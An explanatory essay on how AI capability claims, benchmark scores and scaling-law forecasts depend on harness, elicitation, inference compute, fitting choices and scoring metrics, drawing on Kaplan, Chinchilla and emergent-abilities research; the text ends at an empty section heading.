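# Stating the Conditions of AI Capability Forecasts and Scaling-Law Claims

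## What capability claims state and what they leave out

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can do or what a later model will be able to do. Developers make such claims when they release a model, academics when they test one, and forecasters when they extend a trend. Governments and companies write them into safety rules. Nearly all of these claims are based on test scores, which depend on the conditions of the test as well as on the model. Two careful teams can therefore run the same test on the same model under different conditions and publish different scores that are both correct.

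Take a claim in its barest form: model X scores 60% on benchmark Y. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers. Anyone who wants to use the 60%, to choose a product or to argue for a law, needs to know more:

- Which version of X did the testers run, and what further training had the developer given it?
- Could X search the web or run code, and what software connected it to those tools?
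- How much work went into the prompts and the set-up before the run that counted?
- How much text could X produce in working on each task, and how many attempts did it get?
- Did the testers use all of Y, and were any of its tasks in X's training data?
- What counted as a success: a right answer at the first attempt, or one right answer among ten?

The claim alone leaves all of these questions open. Following a model from its first training to the test helps show why each one matters.

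### From the training run to a working system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. In one stage, *pre-training*, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Training compute is one of the usual inputs to *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its size, data or compute.

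*Post-training* is all the training after this first pass. Developers may train the model on examples from one field, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model works on problems and they reward the outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

A trained model only turns input into output. For a job with many steps, it needs a *harness*, or *scaffold*, which is software that assembles the task description, a list of available tools and a record of earlier steps, and passes all of it to the model. If the model outputs a request to run some code, the harness runs the code, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. It also controls what to drop when the record grows too long, and when to stop. In this vocabulary, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

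*Inference* is running a trained model, and *inference compute* is the computation the model uses while answering. Reasoning systems use much of it on intermediate steps before the final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from model size alone. A claim that gives only a model's name and training compute therefore leaves out a growing share of what produces the score.

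*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a model's abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage breaking a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, a better scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. The institute wants to find the upper limit of what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls only for enough elicitation to suit the test's purpose, which may be to measure typical everyday performance. So "we elicited the model's capabilities" can mean that testers sought the model's upper limit or only its typical performance.

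Much of the interest in capability claims comes from *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires additional safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the strictest kind as lines beyond which development must stop or continue only with extreme caution. Whether a model has crossed such a line may depend on how it was tested.

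### The score as a function of its conditions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model and the harness. With the other conditions written out as well, the score S becomes

S = f(M, P, H, E, C, T, R)

where M is the model as pre-training left it, P its post-training, H the tools and harness, E the elicitation effort, C the inference budget, T the task set and R the scoring rule.

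Changing any one of these can change S even if the others stay fixed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report from a public leaderboard that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's coding product. The six leading models in the standardised harness all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing H therefore moved one model's score by 9.5 points, while changing M among the six leading models moved the score by at most 4.9. Theirs is a position paper, and it limits its thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength.

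The effect can be much smaller on short question-and-answer tests. The research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is) with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, one standard error at these scores is about three points.

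A benchmark's task set and scoring rule can also vary between evaluations. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark. A text-matching program, a suite of software tests or a second language model may score the answers, and the choice of that second model can noticeably change the result.

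The seven letters simplify a good deal. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) divides what C covers into budget allocation, the search method, the rule for combining answers, the rule for stopping, and any calls to a judge. Some influences on scores have no letter. For example, Epoch AI found that certain companies that host open models cut the models' answers short, which lowered the scores. The arguments also interact. A harness that makes a model check its work will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one, so a reader cannot correct for a better harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

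Every capability claim fixes some arguments of f and leaves the rest open. "Model X scores 60% on Y" fixes M and possibly T. Longer publications also leave gaps. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on.

### Four ways to treat a factor

Whoever makes a claim can treat each factor in one of four ways. The example sentences are invented.

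| Treatment | How it looks in a claim |
|---|---|
| Hold it at a stated value | "X scored 60% with a Python interpreter and one attempt per task." |
| Assume that it continues its past trend | "Scores will reach 80% by 2028 if training compute keeps growing as it has since 2020." |
| Exclude it from the model | "This projection does not count gains from inference compute." |
| Not know it | "The developer has not published how much reinforcement learning X received." |

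METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates *time horizons*, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a given probability. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR applies one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of harnesses to every model in a batch. When METR changed the suite and the underlying software, it announced the change and tested models again. This consistency makes the differences between models easier to trust, but a fixed harness may lack a feature that some model needs, and then that model's score understates what it can do.

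A paper can leave a factor out of its model and still rely on it in its forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on a single capability scale, using a statistical model that includes neither time nor compute. The estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over the years, and the paper uses that trend for simple forecasts. Those forecasts depend on whatever drove the rise, including compute, continuing to drive it at the same pace.

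Disclosing an omission is most useful when it tells readers whether the omission makes the result too low or too high. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests larger budgets in a single type of harness and leaves out more elaborate search methods, so it presents its results as a "conservative lower bound" on what additional inference compute can achieve. Other omissions raise results. For example, a test that doesn't check for memorised answers may overstate the model's capability.

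Factors are often unknown, and outsiders often have no way to learn them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and evaluate most of the leading models. An independent tester can hold P constant by always running the same version of a model, without knowing what P consists of. When a claim does not mention a factor, the reader cannot tell which of the four treatments the factor had.

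### Measurement, bound and forecast

How much an omission matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and that more conditions have to hold the further an inference goes beyond the score. Measurements ("it did"), bounds ("it cannot") and forecasts ("it will") are different kinds of claim and need to be kept separate.

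All three use the word "capability", which evaluators often leave undefined, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) complains. One philosophical definition, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports, is that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The same paper separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. In the notation above, performance is a single value of f. Competence is closer to the highest value that f can reach:

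A = the maximum of f over all permitted choices of P, H, E and C, with M, T and R fixed.

The value of A can depend on which set-ups are permitted. The same model may have a different A with a budget of one dollar per task than with a thousand dollars, and OpenAI accordingly treats capability as often dependent on resources. Once the claim names the permitted set-ups, every genuine score from one of them is a lower bound on ability (S ≤ A), apart from sampling error.

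Of all capability claims, a measurement needs the least support, only an accurate account of the set-up and some assurance that the successes were real. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability. This is true only if the model did the task itself, rather than finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the scorer. They also note that a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardised set should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that this result may not carry over to real work, which is not drawn from that set.

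The claim that X cannot do Y is much harder to support, because it covers every permitted set-up, including those nobody has tried. Suppose Y is a set of 100 engineering problems, and a safety policy sets its threshold at 80. One team tests X without tools, finds that it solves 60, and accurately reports "60%, no tools". A newspaper then writes that "X cannot do professional engineering calculations", and an official concludes that X is safely below the threshold.

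A second team reads the 40 failures. In 30 of them, X chose the right method but made an arithmetic error. In the other 10, the method was wrong. The team gives X a Python interpreter. X now solves 27 of the 30 arithmetic cases but fails 2 problems it had solved before, because of errors in its code. The new score is 60 + 27 − 2 = 85.

Both scores are good measurements, but the newspaper and the official drew a bad conclusion from the first one. Tools do not help on every problem, as the two losses show, but anyone with an interpreter can choose not to use it, so the best set-up with tools available can never be worse than the best set-up without them. A score without tools is therefore a lower bound on X's ability and gives very little information about the upper limit. The first result does give some support to the narrower claim that X falls short of 80 without tools, which may be the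 claim someone needs for an examination hall.

Real cases have been more extreme. Barnett and Thiergart report that in the original tests for CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors. In a new scaffold built by Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because no method shows when elicitation is complete.

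That conclusion is hard to escape for claims about what a model can do under any set-up. Safety policies often need only a weaker claim, that a particular kind of attacker could not get dangerous help from the model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that such a claim may be defensible if the evaluators have advantages the attackers lack, such as the freedom to fine-tune the model or a version without safety training. They see no comparable way to justify a similar claim about a system that acts on its own, where the standard is the true limit of what the model can do.

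A forecast depends on the conditions under which its underlying measurements were made, and also on assumptions about everything that will change. Barnett and Thiergart say forecasters need to track all the inputs that raise capability, including architecture, data quality and training methods as well as compute, and need a reliable way to predict capability from them. In 2024 they found no track record that would give confidence in such predictions.

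The invented example shows how an untracked input can distort a forecast. Suppose X is the third model in a series, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and the three score 40, 50 and 60 without tools. A straight line through these scores predicts 70 for the fourth model, also without tools. Now suppose the forecaster uses the second team's score of 85 for X instead. The best-fitting line then climbs 22.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute and puts the fourth model at 103%. The forecaster has wrongly attributed the interpreter's 25 points to training compute, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

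## What a scaling-law fit holds fixed

A straight line through three benchmark scores is a crude scaling law. The laws in the research literature are fitted to dozens or hundreds of training runs, and most of them describe the *loss*, which changes more smoothly than a benchmark score. At each point in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average, over many points, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it falls as the model's predictions improve.

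Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that is still in wide use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers choose the five constants E, A, B, α and β to match the losses of finished runs. (By the custom of this literature, E is not elicitation effort here, and C below is training compute, not the inference budget.)

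Training compute is roughly

C = 6ND

Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count and found differences of at most 10% for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

For a fixed C, a larger model must train on less data. The model size that minimises L under this constraint grows as C^a, and the amount of data grows as C^b, where a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). The exponents a and b add up to 1, and each is 0.5 if α and β are equal.

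*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these give a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and training data, would lower the loss to about 1.92 if the law still held at that scale. That removes a third of the loss above the floor E, but less than 3% of the total. The effect of such a drop on benchmark scores has to be estimated separately.

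### What the constants absorb

N and D are the only variables in the formula, so the constants depend on everything else that affects the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained transformers on one mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and every run used less than one pass through the data. When they repeated part of the analysis on single datasets, the size exponent a was 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code, compared with 0.49 for the full mixture using the same method. The exponent was fairly stable across these datasets, but that doesn't mean the other constants are transferable.

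Larger departures can break the pattern. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that scaling laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, often deviate from the usual trends. They also report that repeating data works well for up to four passes but that the benefit falls to nothing after about 16, so the D in the formula means fresh tokens.

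The training procedure also matters. The *optimiser* is the rule that updates the parameters, and the *learning rate* sets the size of each update. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the learning rate over a schedule matched to the length of each run, because a schedule more than 25% too long gave clearly worse results. They also found that the AdamW optimiser gave lower losses than its predecessor, Adam. A law fitted to Adam runs would therefore tend to overstate the loss of a model trained with AdamW at the same N and D.

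The formula does not include post-training, and the scaling of reinforcement learning is a different subject. In terms of the function f, the law relates two properties of M to a score under a single scoring rule. It does not include tools, prompts or inference compute.

### Two answers to the same question

The Hoffmann paper contradicted an earlier result from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the size exponent by three methods, which gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

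With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's exponents give 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times the parameters and 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times the data. Exponents of 0.5 give ten times each. Here is what that means for a developer who starts with a one-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens:

| | Start | 100× compute, exponent 0.73 | 100× compute, exponent 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 29 billion | 10 billion |
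| Training tokens | 20 billion | 69 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 2.4 | 20 |

The large models of the time were closer to the middle column. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same amount of data. To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of how compute was divided. A smaller, cleaner test used matching settings and a budget of 10^21 FLOP. In that test, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, which is close to the size Kaplan's law gives for that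 budget.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the ratio prescribes because the smaller model will be cheaper to run. A claim that a model is "compute-optimal" normally leaves out the cost of inference.

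### Where Kaplan's exponent came from

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to learning-rate schedules, but two later studies found that the schedules explain little of the gap between the exponents. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a measurement taken early in a run came from a model whose learning rate had barely started to fall, which does make the loss worse.

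Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compared how the two teams counted parameters. A language model's *embedding* is a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of both the parameter count N and the compute C, because the trends across models of different depth were cleaner without it. Hoffmann and colleagues included it. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla law and derived in four steps what Kaplan's team should have seen.

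1. They related the two counts. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, the embedding grows with the network's width and the rest grows with the cube of the width. The total is then N + ωN^(1/3), where N is Kaplan's count. The model sizes in the Chinchilla study give ω ≈ 47,500. By this formula, the embedding makes up 83% of a model with one million other parameters, half of one with ten million, and under 4% of one with 1.5 billion.

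2. They put this total into the Chinchilla formula, which becomes L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B/D^β, with D = C/6N and C now also on Kaplan's count.

3. They solved for the N that gives the lowest loss at each C. The answer is no longer a power law, because the exponent changes with size. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it starts at about 0.76 for the tiniest models, climbs to nearly 1 at around two million counted parameters, and settles at 0.51 for very large models.

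4. They imitated Kaplan's experiment. They generated artificial training curves for 20 model sizes between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters and fitted one power law to the best points. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants.

Going from one to two million counted parameters raises the true total by only 39%, because the embedding grows so slowly. On Kaplan's count, small models therefore gain little from growing, and the best use of a small compute budget is a very small model trained on a lot of data. Going from one to two billion raises the total by 97%. Between those sizes, each doubling of the count comes closer to doubling the total, so the best size rises faster than the square root of compute.

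Pearce and Song then checked this on five real but tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters each. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the question by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of up to 901 million parameters and then corrected the set-up piece by piece. The size exponent fell at each stage, on two different datasets:

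| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Adding learning-rate decay to match each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count omitted roughly 10% of the compute for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. *Warm-up* is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used 3,000 warm-up steps for every model, which was too long for the small ones. Those models needed extra data to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked too high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.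 Kaplan's fixed batch size (the amount of data per update) also left small models with only a few hundred updates, so Porian and colleagues adjusted it along with the learning rate and another optimiser setting.

Both studies attribute much of the gap to parameters and compute that Kaplan's team did not count, and to the use of small models, for which that omission matters. Both recover an exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause of the gap. They also agree that the learning rate needs tuning.

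Pearce and Song differ from Porian and colleagues on how much is left to explain. Pearce and Song get about 0.73 from counting and small scale alone. But Porian and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team had already adjusted that figure for batch size, and that the raw fit gave 0.88. Explaining the raw figure also requires accounting for the warm-up. Counting explains a drop of 0.13 to 0.17 in the Porian experiments and 0.25 in Pearce and Song's tiny runs. The set-ups differ in many ways, and one factor's contribution may well depend on the others, so neither number is a general measure of the effect.

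Kaplan's paper stated how it counted parameters, its warm-up and its range of model sizes, but readers had no measure of how much these choices changed the exponent. According to Porian and colleagues, the law influenced the size of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's study. The exponent of 0.73 described small models reasonably well when parameters were counted in Kaplan's way, but it was a mistake to apply it to models for which the embedding hardly matters.

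### Errors in the curve fitting

Researchers can fit the wrong curve even when they have the right training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate Hoffmann's third method, which produces the formula with five constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They set aside five runs with very little data for their model size and refitted the formula to the other 240.

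Their curve fitted much better than the published one, partly because the published constants were rounded. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. The team confirmed this.

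The same fault produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. The new estimate of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, agrees with the results of their other two methods.

Small errors in the fitted constants matter more the further a forecast extends beyond the range of the runs. For a one-billion-parameter model, which is inside that range, Hoffmann's first method put the optimal amount of training data at 20 billion tokens and the faulty third method put it at 27 billion. For a ten-trillion-parameter model, the figures were 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion. At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's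 team used to train it. The replication covers only part of the data, and its loss values are accurate only to within about 0.01, but it does not overturn the main Chinchilla result.

Many scaling papers would not allow a check like this. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 of them and drew up a four-part checklist of what authors should report. Set beside their counts, it looks like this:

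| Part of the checklist | What authors should report | How many of the 51 papers do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The form of the law, its variables and the reasons for it | 36 define their variables |
| Training set-up | Number and sizes of models, data, method of counting parameters and FLOP, training settings | 40 describe the set-up |
| Data collection | Which saved models, which test data and metric, any adjustment of the values | 29 describe the evaluation; 17 provide scores or saved models |
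| Fitting | Error measure, algorithm and its settings, starting values, data used, validation | 28 describe the curve fitting; 19 provide analysis code |

Kaplan's faults, in parameter count and warm-up, fall under training set-up, and Hoffmann's early stop falls under fitting. Readers cannot check for an error like Hoffmann's in the 23 papers that do not describe their curve fitting. The counts measure only whether a paper mentions each item, so a paper can mention them all and still have a flawed fit.

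### The range of runs behind the fit

Even a full report of how a scaling law was fit would not establish how far it can be extrapolated. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a researcher can extrapolate. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than two billion parameters, and most trained only models with fewer than one billion.

A set of runs covers a range of tokens per parameter as well as a range of model sizes. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that extrapolation can be unreliable if the tokens-per-parameter range is too narrow. Suppose every run uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN. As the models grow, the size term and the data term shrink together. If α and β are equal, the loss above the floor is (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and the runs determine only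 the sum in the brackets, not A and B separately.

In a hypothetical example, α and β are both 1/3 and every run uses 8 tokens per parameter, so k^α = 2. One researcher fits A = 300 and B = 600, and another fits A = 500 and B = 200. A + B/k^α is 600 in both cases, so the two laws fit every run equally well, whatever the size of the model. For a billion-parameter model, both predict a loss 0.60 above the floor. With 1,000 tokens per parameter, where k^α = 10, the first law predicts 0.36 above the floor for the same model and the second predicts 0.52. More runs at 8 tokens per parameter could not distinguish between the two laws.

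Real exponents are close but seldom equal, so the data can in principle separate the two terms, but only poorly. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a planned set of ratios is diverse enough and applied it to 24 published designs. Eleven passed, including Hoffmann's. Of the 13 that failed, three used a single ratio. Most failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues describe as a weakly determined split between model and data, not a useless fit. In their own experiments, designs with more varied ratios predicted unseen runs better than a design with 12 fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. The models had 5 to 77 million parameters and shared one architecture and training recipe, so the size of the advantage for large models is unknown, although the algebra of the single-ratio case doesn't depend on scale.

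A study that trains every model at the same ratio of data to parameters can support a forecast for a larger model at that ratio. It is weak evidence of how much of the improvement came from parameters and how much from data, or of what a heavily overtrained model would achieve.

The form of the law is a further assumption. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one, because the two terms simply add. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of training runs and found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They propose

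L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

where k is now an exponent that ties the two terms together. Kaplan's original law had a similar link, and k = 1 gives back the Chinchilla formula.

Inside the fitted range, both formulas have average errors below 1%. For models beyond that range in both size and data, the Chinchilla form's loss predictions were off by 5.2% on average on Meta's own grid of 134 runs, and the new form's by 0.7%. But that comparison used only three runs, and on the other, larger grid the errors were nearly the same (2.5% against 2.3%). When only size or only data went beyond the range, the new form was clearly better on both grids.

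Most of the loss is the floor E, which scaling cannot reduce, so an error of a few per cent of the total loss can be a large share of the reducible part. In the worked example of a 70-billion-parameter model, 5% of the total loss is about 0.10, nearly two thirds of the amount that further scaling could remove.

Videau and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla form to a lower-compute selection of runs from the same grids, with only the smallest models and the shortest training runs. Its far error rose from 5.2% to 14.6% on Meta's grid and from 2.5% to 9.8% on the other. The formula, the training recipe and the target models stayed the same, so the increase came from the choice of runs alone. The new form had much lower errors on this selection, 1.2% and 1.5%.

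The choice of formula also affects how developers use a scaling law. At frontier compute budgets, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by up to a factor of 100 between the two forms, even though both fit the affordable runs to within 1%.

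## From training loss to performance on tasks

A scaling law that predicts the loss perfectly may still not predict what a model can do. The loss is an average over every token in the text, and any one skill affects only a few of those tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% each time, while a larger model gives it 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but this lowers the average over all tokens by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites work reporting that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on tasks.

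To predict a score, forecasters usually add a second step that links the loss to the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form of this step:

y = a·exp(cx) + b

Here y is the score, and x measures how well the model predicts a *validation* text, which is kept out of its training. Researchers fit a, b and c separately for each task. Each fit uses a particular validation text, task, prompt format and scoring rule (or *metric*), and the prediction may fail if any of these changes.

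### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions OpenAI made before GPT-4 finished training. One was the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's early results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

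The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A problem's *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The others came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

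This was a real forecast over a long range, but a narrow one. The method cannot handle problems that small models never solve, which are the ones on which a new ability would show up. The average log pass rate also differs from the usual score. If a model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. OpenAI did not claim to have predicted the 67% that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval as a whole.

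Outsiders can't repeat the fit because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute and plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The company also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP,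 while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23.

One case from Wei and colleagues shows why claims that language models can't do a task need caution. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, later did clearly better than chance without the architectural change they had proposed. Wei and colleagues did not treat the scale at which such abilities appear as fixed, and noted that better data might lower it.

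A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L

For a 20-token answer this gives:

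| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as per-token accuracy p rises, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 80% accuracy per token, a model will more likely than not get every question wrong on a 50-question test, and a reader may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

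Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, 90% per-token accuracy would mean 90% of answers were right, instead of the 12% expected with independent errors. A forecaster would have to check how closely a real model follows the curve the formula gives.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps turned into smooth improvement when they rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. Even under the strict metric, the smallest models scored above chance once there were more test questions. They also looked at the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade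 that counts only the most probable option.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among models that scored close to chance. But they could not tell from this improvement at what scale the scores would rise. They also pointed out that scores can jump on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

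Multiple-choice questions pose a particular forecasting problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% scores a point if each of the three wrong options gets 20%, but not if one of them gets 50%. The forecaster must therefore predict how the model will divide probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it will give the right one.

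Metric choice does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports sharp transitions in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures that change abruptly at the same time. But much of this evidence comes from following one model through its training. An abrupt change during training does not show that final scores will jump as models get larger.

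Even when a strict metric explains a jump in scores, it may be the right metric, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with a single wrong digit. Forecasters should also track a smoother measure, since it may show progress long before the strict score moves.

### Predicting scores from other scores

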